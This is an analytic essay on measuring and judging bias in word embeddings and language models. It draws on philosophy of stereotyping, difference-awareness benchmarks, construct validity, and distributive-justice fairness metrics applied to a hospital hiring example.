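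Her distinction applies well to embeddings, although she wasn't writing about them. A word vector does not record the conditions under which its associations hold. A company that trains an embedding on American news and uses it to rank CVs in Norway is projecting the American associations onto Norway, whether or not anyone has decided that this is reasonable.

In the talk *Base rate neglect in the service of modal knowledge*, Munton (2021) goes further and asks whether there can be good epistemic reasons to misrepresent a base rate. She considers rules about gender stereotypes and the representation of minorities in children's books. A book in which every nurse is a woman is nearly accurate, but a child who reads only such books may not learn that men can be nurses. Knowing how things are can conflict with knowing how they could be. The argument seems strongest for children, who don't read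 picture books to learn employment statistics. An adult who wants to know how many nurses are men is better served by the true figure, perhaps alongside some pictures of male nurses.

Erin Beeghly defines stereotyping broadly, as judging a person by group membership, whether or not the generalisation about the group is true. By this definition, an insurer that charges young drivers more is stereotyping them, though perhaps there is nothing wrong with that. Introducing her book *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?*, Beeghly (2025) describes a photograph of Barbara Gittings, an early American gay rights activist, holding a sign that asked people to judge homosexuals as individuals. That request would make sense even if some generalisation about gay people were accurate.

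But for Beeghly, failing to treat people as individuals is only one way stereotyping can be wrong. In a talk, *Disrespect, Harm, and Wrongful Stereotyping*, she proposed that stereotyping is wrongful when it is disrespectful or causes harm. In her book, she adds prejudice and the loss of equality or freedom. These wrongs tend to occur together, but none is present in every case.

Puddifoot (2026), in her *Book Review* of Beeghly's work, doubts that a list of wrongs can settle disagreements. If a politician stereotypes an opponent, defenders may deny that it was disrespectful, or concede that it was but say the benefits outweighed the disrespect. Beeghly relies partly on the testimony of marginalised people, but under her definition everyone has been stereotyped, so Puddifoot asks whose experience should count. Someone auditing an embedding would face the same difficulty. Beeghly gives good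 reasons for not treating accuracy as sufficient, but no rule for deciding when an accurate association is acceptable.

### Harm without a decision

In the cases so far, someone has judged or ranked a person. A page of image results in which every nurse is a woman doesn't involve judging anyone, but it may still cause representational harm, whether or not it matches the proportion of nurses who are women.

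If the objection is to harm, it needs evidence about what such pages do to the people who see them. Yun and colleagues argue that some biased output is wrong whatever its consequences. They use Deborah Hellman's theory that discrimination is wrong when it is demeaning. A demeaning act expresses that someone has lower worth, and it requires enough power to lower that person's status. For Hellman, an act can be demeaning even if it doesn't lower the person's status, and whatever the intention behind it, which makes the theory easier to apply to software.

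Yun and colleagues' main example is a 2021 study by Lucy and Bamman of stories that GPT-3 wrote from single sentences taken from 402 contemporary works of fiction. The stories linked female characters with family, emotions and body parts, and male characters with politics, war, sports and crime. Prompts that used words associated with power didn't remove the difference. Yun and colleagues regard this as demeaning because it repeats a long history of treating women as bodies or carers. For the power requirement, they point to the use of language models in areas such as debt collection and the military.

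That second step is less convincing. The power to collect a debt isn't obviously the power to lower women's status by writing a story, and an argument for the latter would probably have to rely on how many people read such stories and how the stories affect them. Other theories of discrimination would require different evidence. Lippert-Rasmussen holds that discrimination is wrong when it is because it makes people worse off, while Sophia Moreau is concerned with people's freedom to make decisions about their own lives.

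Still, Hellman's theory explains why some associations matter more than others of the same size. Yun and colleagues note that few people would object if a model wrote about more cat lovers than dog lovers. Nursing isn't a shameful job, so a page of female nurses may demean nobody. But next to a page of male doctors, it may suggest that men make decisions and women assist them. An association score for a single word can't capture this, because the meaning comes from the combination. Yun and colleagues also mention a published benchmark that treats an exchange student who stars in art shows as a stereotype and one who stars at football as its opposite, though it is hard to see whom the art example demeans.

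### The debiasing dilemma

Deery and Bailey think that leaving an association in a model can do ethical harm, and so can removing it. They call a model descriptively accurate if it reflects how people use language, and normatively correct if it reflects how people ought to use it. The dilemma arises when a model produces biased output *because* it is descriptively accurate. Leaving the bias in risks spreading it to many more readers, some of whose writing will become training data for the next model. Removing it can hide information that people need to notice and correct an injustice.

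They illustrate the second drawback with an imaginary camera, the iBlur, which blurs anything morally objectionable. Its pictures would be pleasant but useless for identifying a robber. Speech recognition, like an ordinary camera, needs to record accurately. If someone says that a wife should be as obedient as a slave, the transcript has to contain those words. The need for an accurate record doesn't justify a chatbot giving that answer when someone asks how obedient a wife should be.

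Image search is a less clear case. In 2018, women ran 5% of the 500 largest American companies, and Google changed its results for "CEO" to show a higher proportion of women. Someone who relied on the new results might not realise how few women held the job. Deery and Bailey don't say Google was wrong. They also doubt this is a true case of the dilemma, because search results probably weren't accurate to begin with.

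Where the dilemma does arise, they generally prefer to keep the model accurate and control its output, just as orchestras have musicians audition behind a screen instead of trying to rid the judges of bias. Yun and colleagues reply that, for large language models, the danger of perpetuating stereotypes outweighs the value of keeping them in the model. They give no measurements and suggest that researchers compare the two.

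The dilemma seems real but narrower than it first appears. A company can debias the copy of a model it deploys and keep the original for people who study prejudice, so the conflict remains only where one output has to serve both purposes, as a page of search results might. "Accurate" is also somewhat ambiguous. An embedding that accurately reflects how people write is good evidence of their prejudices but may be poor evidence of how many chief executives are women, which is what the search example requires.

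Debiasing can also hide an association without removing it. Gonen and Goldberg found that removing the gender direction left words grouped mostly as before. An auditor using a simple measure would then miss an association that a classifier could still use.

### Can a model tell custom from prejudice?

Controlling the output would be easier if models treated acceptable and unacceptable associations differently. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that they can't, because of how they learn. He compares three statements:

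- Nurses work in healthcare.
- Nurses often wear blue on duty.
- Nurses often put on dresses for formal events.

Some associations with "nurse" are true because of what the word means, while others, such as wearing blue clothing or being a woman, merely happen to be true. It is fine to use blue clothing to guess who is a nurse at work, but it would be inappropriate to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit.

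A language model learns to assign high probability to the text that people write. In that text, "nurse" often occurs near "hospital" and often near "she". Resnik argues that a model trained only on such patterns has no basis for distinguishing which are part of a word's meaning, which are harmless facts and which it shouldn't use.

Resnik doesn't expect later training to solve the problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Developers also penalise the new model for moving too far from the old one, since otherwise it may produce gibberish that scores well. Resnik thinks this penalty preserves much of the biased structure. He cites Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models could describe African Americans in positive terms while still showing prejudice against speakers of African American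 English.

Resnik admits that he hasn't proved his claim, and one reason to doubt it is that people also write about meaning and prejudice. A sentence about a nurse who has never worked in healthcare usually comes with an explanation, and women doctors complain in print about patients who mistake them for nurses. Such patterns could help a model distinguish the three statements, but they would probably help word2vec very little. As one reader commented under Narayanan's post, an article attacking the association between men and programming would probably strengthen it, because the words still appear together. Models that process whole sentences have more information to use.

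Resnik answers that a model's ability to explain the difference when asked isn't evidence that its internal representations reflect it. He suggests designing systems that separate the stable meaning of a word from what it conveys in context, since gender isn't part of the stable meaning of "nurse". This would separate healthcare from dresses but not dresses from blue clothing, because neither kind of clothing is part of the word's meaning. The system would still need some account of which facts it may use and when.

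### When treating groups alike is the mistake

A system that avoided every association with a social group would make other mistakes. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop that forbids staff to wear anything on their heads. American law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religion, so the shop may have to accept a hijab though it can refuse a baseball cap. A model that treats the two alike gets the law wrong and disadvantages Muslim women. Wang, Phan and colleagues also report that Google's Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China.

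Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated differences between groups as undesirable. They wrote eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it doesn't. Four of the benchmarks are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts such as laws or employment figures. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on stated values, for example that it is more harmful to assume something about a person when the assumption matches a stereotype.

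In the questions that call for a distinction, let A be the number of times a model picks the right group, B the number of times it picks the wrong one, and C the number of times it finds no difference. In the other questions, let F be the number of times it picks either group, which is always a mistake. The two scores are

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + F)

DiffAware measures how many real differences the model recognises. CtxtAware measures how well it avoids reporting differences that don't exist. If A is 600, B is 100, C is 300 and F is 200, the scores are 0.6 and 0.75. Guessing gives one third on both. Readers need both scores, because a model that picked a group in only ten questions, and was right each time, would have a CtxtAware of 1 but a DiffAware of 0.01.

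Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored a near-perfect 0.95 or more on two established fairness benchmarks, but seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Prompts asking for unbiased answers lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. For instance, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

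The descriptive results are more persuasive than the normative ones. One descriptive question asks which group is overrepresented among social and human service assistants in the United States, and the right answer is black workers. An association test could count the same link between a race and a job as bias. In the normative benchmarks, a low score may only mean that a model applies different values. One normative question asks whether there should be more effort to increase the number of black management analysts, and a person who opposes affirmative action would reject the official answer. Wang and colleagues accept that people may dispute these values and advise against averaging the eight scores.

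The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports results for a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with 22 combinations of prompts. On the benchmark about offensive phrases, the model's DiffAware score ranged from 0.015 to 0.444 and its CtxtAware score from 0.017 to 0.891. Larger models' scores may vary less, but a score from a single prompt is weak evidence that a model can't recognise a difference.

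Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models can often recognise differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule. They had models first decide whether the groups call for different treatment and then answer the question. In tests of ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four normative benchmarks, this two-step method gave the highest DiffAware in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. That count leaves out CtxtAware, which matters because, as Wang and colleagues' results show, a prompt can raise DiffAware just by making a model differentiate more often.

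Zhang and colleagues also looked inside some of the models, which bears on Resnik's demand for evidence beyond a model's answers. They gave a model the same question with a label for either equal or different treatment, and recorded which internal units changed most. Switching off the units linked to different treatment lowered DiffAware by about 17% on average. Switching off those linked to equal treatment lowered correct answers to the equal-treatment questions by about 35%. Switching off random units had much less effect. The models therefore seem to represent the two principles separately. But the researchers supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can work out on its own which principle a question calls for. Correcting the label from the first stage sometimes didn't improve the final answer, and sometimes made it worse.

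## How can the choice of a measure be justified?

A vendor may tell a hospital choosing between two embedding models that one is "less gender-biased". The claim is usually based on a score, and the hospital needs a reason to believe that the score measures gender bias and that a model with a lower score is fairer.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, look to the social sciences for reasons that can justify a measure. Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status, which Jacobs and Wallach call constructs. To measure a construct, researchers choose quantities they can observe and make assumptions about how these relate to it. The resulting procedure is called an operationalization, and its construct validity is the degree to which its scores measure the construct.

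A clear example is software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The construct was a patient's need for care, but the software predicted the patient's future costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients it picked were black. Black patients had had less access to care, so their past costs understated how ill they were. Even perfect predictions of cost would have understated their need for care.

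Jacobs and Wallach regard fairness as an essentially contested construct, meaning that people hold conflicting views of what it is. A fairness metric can therefore implement only some of these views, whether or not its designers say which. They argue that the COMPAS dispute was about values, although it looked like one about formulas, and that the mathematics hid the choice from the people it affected most. That seems right for the conflict between error rates and precision. It doesn't apply to every conflict between bias scores, because two rankings can differ only because of noise or vector length, which doesn't reflect a difference in values.

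### Testing one claim

Suppose the vendor's evidence is that the WEAT effect size for associating men with careers and women with family fell from 1.2 in the old model to 0.4 in the new one (these numbers are invented). Jacobs and Wallach would check the score's reliability and then seven kinds of validity.

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives similar results when the construct hasn't changed. One New York teacher's effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year, which is more likely to reflect an unreliable score than a change in his teaching. The vendor could repeat the test with other first names. If the new model's effect size then varied between 0.2 and 1.3, the improvement would mean little.

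A measure has *face validity* if its results look plausible. Before whitening, GPT-2's vectors implied that weapons are more pleasant than musical instruments. A similar result from a bias measure would be a reason to distrust it. Plausibility is subjective, so face validity can rule out a bad measure but can't show that a measure is good.

*Content validity* is whether the measure covers the whole construct, and it has three parts. First, the vendor has to say what it means by gender bias, such as an association or unfair treatment. Second, the measure has to include everything relevant and nothing else. This test leaves out leadership, science and appearance, as well as people who are neither men nor women. Third, the formula has to combine its components in the right way. WEAT averages over words, so opposite associations can cancel out, even though one woman's advantage elsewhere doesn't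 help another woman who loses a job.

A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other, already validated measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poor measure creates false confidence. COMPAS scores, for example, would probably agree with other risk scores that treat arrests as crimes. Two association tests that use the same badly chosen names may agree for a similar reason. Convergent validity is especially hard to establish in embedding research because the field has no generally accepted measure to compare new ones with.

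A measure has *discriminant validity* if its score doesn't reflect other constructs. In the comparison by Badilla and colleagues, removing gender from word2vec also sharply lowered one measure of religious bias, probably because the vectors had become shorter. The vendor could check whether the association between flowers and pleasantness has also fallen in the new model. If it has, the model may just be worse at representing associations of any kind.

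*Predictive validity* is whether the score is related to things outside the test that should be related to the construct. Here, the obvious example is the gap between equally qualified men and women on the hospital's shortlist. This differs from the usual check in machine learning, which is whether a model predicts new data of the kind it was trained on.

A measure has *hypothesis validity* if its scores support what researchers already have good reason to believe. Women entered many professions during the twentieth century, so embeddings trained on newspapers from successive decades should associate those professions less and less with men. If a measure showed the reverse, researchers would first doubt the measure. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that hypothesis validity is not clearly distinct from predictive validity.

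*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the score. An accurate measurement of someone's standing height is a bad guide to the height of a kitchen counter if that person uses a wheelchair. When school districts judged teachers by their pupils' test results, teachers taught to the test. If customers reward a low WEAT score, vendors could delete the gender direction, which lowers the score but leaves words grouped mostly as before. Jacobs and Wallach follow an earlier theorist, Messick, in counting such consequences as part of validity. One might object that the fault lies in how people use the measure, since a ruler is accurate whatever anyone builds with it, but the hospital has to consider the consequences either way.

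These checks have no pass mark, because validity is a matter of degree. The vendor's evidence might support the narrower claim that the new model associates these male names less strongly with these career words. To justify calling the model "less gender-biased", the vendor would need to do most of the work described above.

### Saying what the harm is

Researchers have often not justified their choice of measure. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on social bias in language technology, 54 of them about embeddings. They recorded the harms stated as each paper's motivation and the harms its technique measured or reduced. A paper could count in more than one category.

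| Category | Papers with this motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair allocation of goods or opportunities | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations between language and system behaviour | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

About 16% of the papers Blodgett and colleagues surveyed gave only a vague motivation or none, and 32% had no apparent moral concern, often focusing on performance instead. Even papers with a clear motivation often didn't explain who would be harmed and how. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite later harms, such as unfair filtering of CVs, as their justification without measuring those harms. Blodgett and colleagues credit WEAT with drawing on psychology, which most techniques did not.

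The percentages describe what researchers wrote, and a paper can measure a real harm without discussing it. That possibility explains the gap between 30% and 4% less well, because those papers did name unfair allocation.

The survey led to three recommendations:

1. Researchers should use work from outside computer science on language and social hierarchy, and treat representational harms as harmful in themselves.
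2. They should state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.
3. They should learn from the people a system affects, and question who has the power to decide what gets built.

Blodgett and colleagues discuss software that rates tweets as more offensive when they contain features of African-American English. Many people already regard that variety as bad English and its speakers as less able, and the software repeats that judgement. It may also lead platforms to delete the speakers' posts, or push the speakers to write differently. An accuracy figure alone would show that the software does worse on this variety, but it would not capture these harms.

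The second recommendation is the easiest for the vendor to follow. A statement such as "the old model ranked men below equally qualified women for nursing jobs, so those men lost interviews" identifies the harm and the people harmed, and the hospital can test the claim.

Signs of progress since 2020 are mixed. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to the use of language models as judges, so at least the vocabulary has spread. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. They found problems in how the benchmarks defined, tested and scored what they were meant to measure, and only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

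Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, finds a similar weakness in fairness audits, which typically compare a single number with a fixed threshold. One common threshold is the four-fifths rule, which flags a group whose rate of positive decisions is below 80% of another group's. If a fair tool shortlists half of all applicants at random, a group of ten has about a 17% chance of getting three places or fewer, which would break the rule by luck alone. Ferrara proposes hypothesis tests that adapt to the size of the group, and accepts that some groups are too small for any conclusion.

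Neither Bean and colleagues nor Ferrara repeated the 2020 survey, and the benchmarks cover far more than bias, so the size of any improvement is unknown. Researchers' awareness of validity seems to have grown faster than their practices have changed.

### Two assumptions about the data

An employer that measures bias in decisions instead of vectors still has to choose a criterion. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace that choice to beliefs about data. They distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on, such as knowledge of a job (the construct space); the features an employer can record, such as years of experience (the observed space); and the decisions themselves. A program receives only the recorded features, so its fairness depends on how those features relate to the qualities in the construct space, which nobody can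 check directly.

People fill this gap with one of two assumptions. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that records reflect people's real qualities with little distortion. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of qualities, so a large difference in the records must come from somewhere else, such as biased exam questions. The second can also be a moral stance, which leaves the mathematics unchanged. Someone may accept that the groups now differ in skill but think a decision should ignore the difference because it comes from things like the quality of local schools.

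Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, prove that each assumption supports a different criterion. By their standard, a system shouldn't amplify disparity, meaning that the gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions shouldn't exceed the real gap in the relevant quality. They look for a criterion that prevents amplification but still permits a perfect predictor of that quality. This criterion is statistical parity if the groups are equal, and equalized odds if the records are accurate.

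The screening system in the opening example could be one that ranks CVs and shortlists the highest-scoring applicants. According to the records, 50% of group A and 20% of group B were suitable. The system shortlisted 50% of group A and 32% of group B, and its error rates were 20% in both groups.

| | If the records are accurate | If the groups are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Real gap in suitability | 30 points | 0 points |
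| Gap in shortlisting | 18 points | 18 points |
| Does the system amplify disparity? | no | yes |
| Matching criterion | equalized odds | statistical parity |
| Result | pass | fail |

Either assumption can cause harm if it is wrong. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in group B were suitable, but biased managers recorded only 20 of them as suitable. The system shortlisted 16 of those 20. If it treated the other 30 like everyone else recorded as unsuitable, it shortlisted six of them. In total, it shortlisted 22 of the 50 suitable people in group B, or 44%, compared with 80% in group A. An audit for equalized odds would miss this difference because it would use the managers' records.

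If the records were accurate, enforcing parity would limit the hospital's accuracy, as Zhao and Gordon's theorem implies. Friedler and colleagues add that the better-qualified group would then have a complaint, because some of its members would lose places to less skilled people.

Yeom and Tschantz think that neither extreme is likely to be true, and propose a test for the cases in between. Let α be the fraction of the recorded gap that is real. The system passes if

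gap in decisions ≤ α × gap in the records

The condition here is 0.18 ≤ α × 0.30, so the system passes if at least 60% of the recorded gap is real. Asking whether that much of the gap is real is more useful than asking which assumption is true. The hospital can't tell from the records, but it might get some evidence from a practical test that assessors mark without knowing who took it.

Yeom and Tschantz acknowledge that a small gap in decisions isn't enough for fairness. If half of each group is suitable, a system can satisfy parity perfectly by shortlisting the suitable half of one group and the unsuitable half of the other.

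They find no similar support for equal precision, the criterion used to defend COMPAS. With the base rates above, a system could shortlist 98% of group A and 2% of group B and still satisfy a version of it. In both groups, about 51% of those shortlisted and 19% of those rejected would be suitable. But someone who thinks accurate scores are fair whatever gap they produce will reject amplification as the standard. The proofs don't refute this view, because they only show what follows from accepting that standard.

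Even accurate records don't guarantee fairness between individuals. Friedler and colleagues define a fair process as one that gives similar people similar decisions, and prove that a process that makes yes-or-no decisions can't always do this. Two nearly identical applicants can have nearly identical scores and still fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

The same person can reasonably make different assumptions in different cases. Friedler and colleagues cite John Roemer's view that people should answer for their own efforts and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth. A university might therefore discount differences between school leavers, while a hospital hiring a senior nurse might take similar differences between applicants at face value. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, similarly classifies ranking methods by whether they aim for equal outcomes or equal treatment.

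### From a theory of justice to a metric

These assumptions concern whether the records are right, but a criterion also reflects a view about what people are owed. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, break that view into four choices:

1. What do people gain or lose from a decision? This is the utility, U.
2. Which groups should be compared? They choose socially important groups, such as those defined by gender or race, if membership plausibly affects the predictions or outcomes.
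3. Who has an equal claim? A feature J, such as need or merit, identifies people whose claims are the same.
4. Which pattern of distribution is just?

If the just pattern is equality, groups a and b should have the same average utility among people with equal claims:

E(U | J = j, group a) = E(U | J = j, group b)

Familiar criteria are special cases of this formula. Let U be 1 for an applicant who is shortlisted and 0 otherwise. If all applicants have equal claims, the formula is statistical parity. If claims depend on suitability, it is equalized odds. If only suitable applicants have a claim, it requires equal true positive rates and ignores false positives. An employer who defends one of these criteria is also defending an answer to the third question.

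The choice of utility can matter as much, because a measure that counts loan approval as a benefit misses the harm done when borrowers default. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) describes simulations by Liu and colleagues in which a bank equalised its approval rates across groups. In many runs, people in the disadvantaged group received loans they couldn't repay, and defaulting left them worse off than a refusal would have.

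To see what the pattern contributes, suppose a hospital can choose between three tools and cares only about suitable applicants. The tools differ partly in how many places they give to unsuitable applicants. The numbers below are invented.

| Tool | Suitable men shortlisted | Suitable women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 55% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |

Egalitarianism selects tool 1. Maximin, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, selects tool 2. Prioritarianism adds up the groups' utilities but gives the worse-off group extra weight. If that weight is double, the totals for the three tools are 1.50, 1.80 and 1.95, so it selects tool 3. Sufficientarianism requires only that each group reach a minimum. If that minimum is 50%, all three tools are acceptable.

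Replacing tool 2 with tool 1 would make suitable men and suitable women both worse off, just to make them equal. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The objection matters in practice, since *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) identifies cases where constraints meant to improve fairness left some subgroups significantly worse off.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, whatever socially important group they belong to. They test this principle on an example in which a teacher grades papers by 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. In each group, two thirds of the A grades and two thirds of the B grades are correct. But only 2 of the 102 Buddhists whose papers deserve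 an A get one, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims.

If the quality of a paper is what justifies a grade, this is unfair to the Buddhists, and equalized odds is the criterion that detects it. Equal precision would follow from the principle only if people's claims depended on the decision itself and their benefit depended on the true outcome. That is hard to believe about exams, because receiving an A doesn't make a student deserve one. Loi and colleagues accept that in many situations their principle may support neither criterion.

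In *What’s Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi revise the four-part method they had helped to develop. They point out that most theories of justice are about individuals, while group metrics compare averages. For example, suppose everyone in a group needs one pill to recover. If half the group gets two pills and half gets none, the average is one pill each, which looks sufficient, but half the group stays ill.

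They therefore recommend two tests. One measures how far individuals are from the just distribution, and the other measures whether the shortfalls affect some groups more than others. For the pills, this means counting how many people get at least one, then comparing that share between groups. Both are necessary. A bank that decides loans by tossing a coin treats groups alike but ignores what individuals deserve. If 95% of people have enough and the other 5% all belong to one group, the distribution may look nearly just overall while failing that group.

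Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe a two-step process of choosing a specific conception of fairness that suits the context, such as equal access to care, and then turning it into a metric. They reject the alternative of reporting every available metric, because someone still has to decide which one matters.

The method makes a choice explicit but can't guarantee a good one. A vendor could compute a dozen metrics and then adopt whichever theory of justice makes its product look fair. The four choices are more convincing if the hospital makes them before it sees any results. They also require something that people gain or lose, so they apply to the shortlist much more naturally than to the vector for "nurse". For representational harms, it is more useful to explain the harm directly, as Blodgett and colleagues advise, than to invent a quantity of utility.

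### Injustice outside the system

All these methods evaluate one system at a time. Suppose boys in a town learn at school that nursing isn't for men, so hardly any later apply for nursing jobs at the hospital. The hospital's ranking of applicants could still satisfy every criterion, and an audit of it would contain no data on the men who never applied.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Hertweck and colleagues discuss, objects more generally that a fairness metric reduces a decision system to a number and leaves out "power structures and social dynamics", so it can't detect structural injustice. Jacobs and Wallach likewise note that the usual metrics ignore the society around a system, and doubt that such metrics could remedy historical injustice. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* describes a broad view of equality of opportunity, in which society should give people of similar ability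 and ambition similar chances of success. Those chances depend on things like school funding, so an audit of a hiring tool couldn't show that a society has made them equal.

A metric can even miss the effects of the tool itself. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of an interview at each of four hospitals. If the hospitals decide independently, the chance of at least one interview is about 94%. If all four use the same ranking and cut-off, it is 50%, because one low score means four rejections. Each hospital's own figures could be the same in both cases.

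Measuring more than one system partly solves this last problem. An auditor could follow applicants across all four hospitals and count how many get no interview anywhere. Ferrara takes this approach to networks and rankings, and treats fairness as a property of interactions between people and systems as well as of single predictions. But wider measurement still depends on what someone has recorded, and it can't settle who should have the power to decide.

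Another reply is that an organisation has duties even if it can't reform society. *Relative notions of fairness* sets out a middle view that decision-makers should discount differences that come from past injustice. Texas, for example, guarantees places at its state universities to students in the top 10% of their high-school class, which helps able students from poorly funded schools. The middle view changes the answer to the third question in the four-part method, so that people have equal claims if they did equally well given their opportunities. A metric can then take some account of injustice outside the system.

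The middle view leaves unclear how far a decision-maker should go. At the extreme, it could require a bank to lend to people who can't repay because their families suffered injustices. It also places the cost on the decision-maker instead of the taxpayer.

Hertweck and colleagues agree with Kasirzadeh's objection and urge practitioners not to treat a satisfied criterion as proof of fairness. They still use the metrics, but only to examine what the available data can reveal about one system. That seems right. The objection shows that a good score doesn't imply a just society, but finding and correcting an error still helps an applicant whom this tool underrates. Blodgett and colleagues raise the possibility that the hospital shouldn't automate the ranking at all, which no comparison of two models can test.
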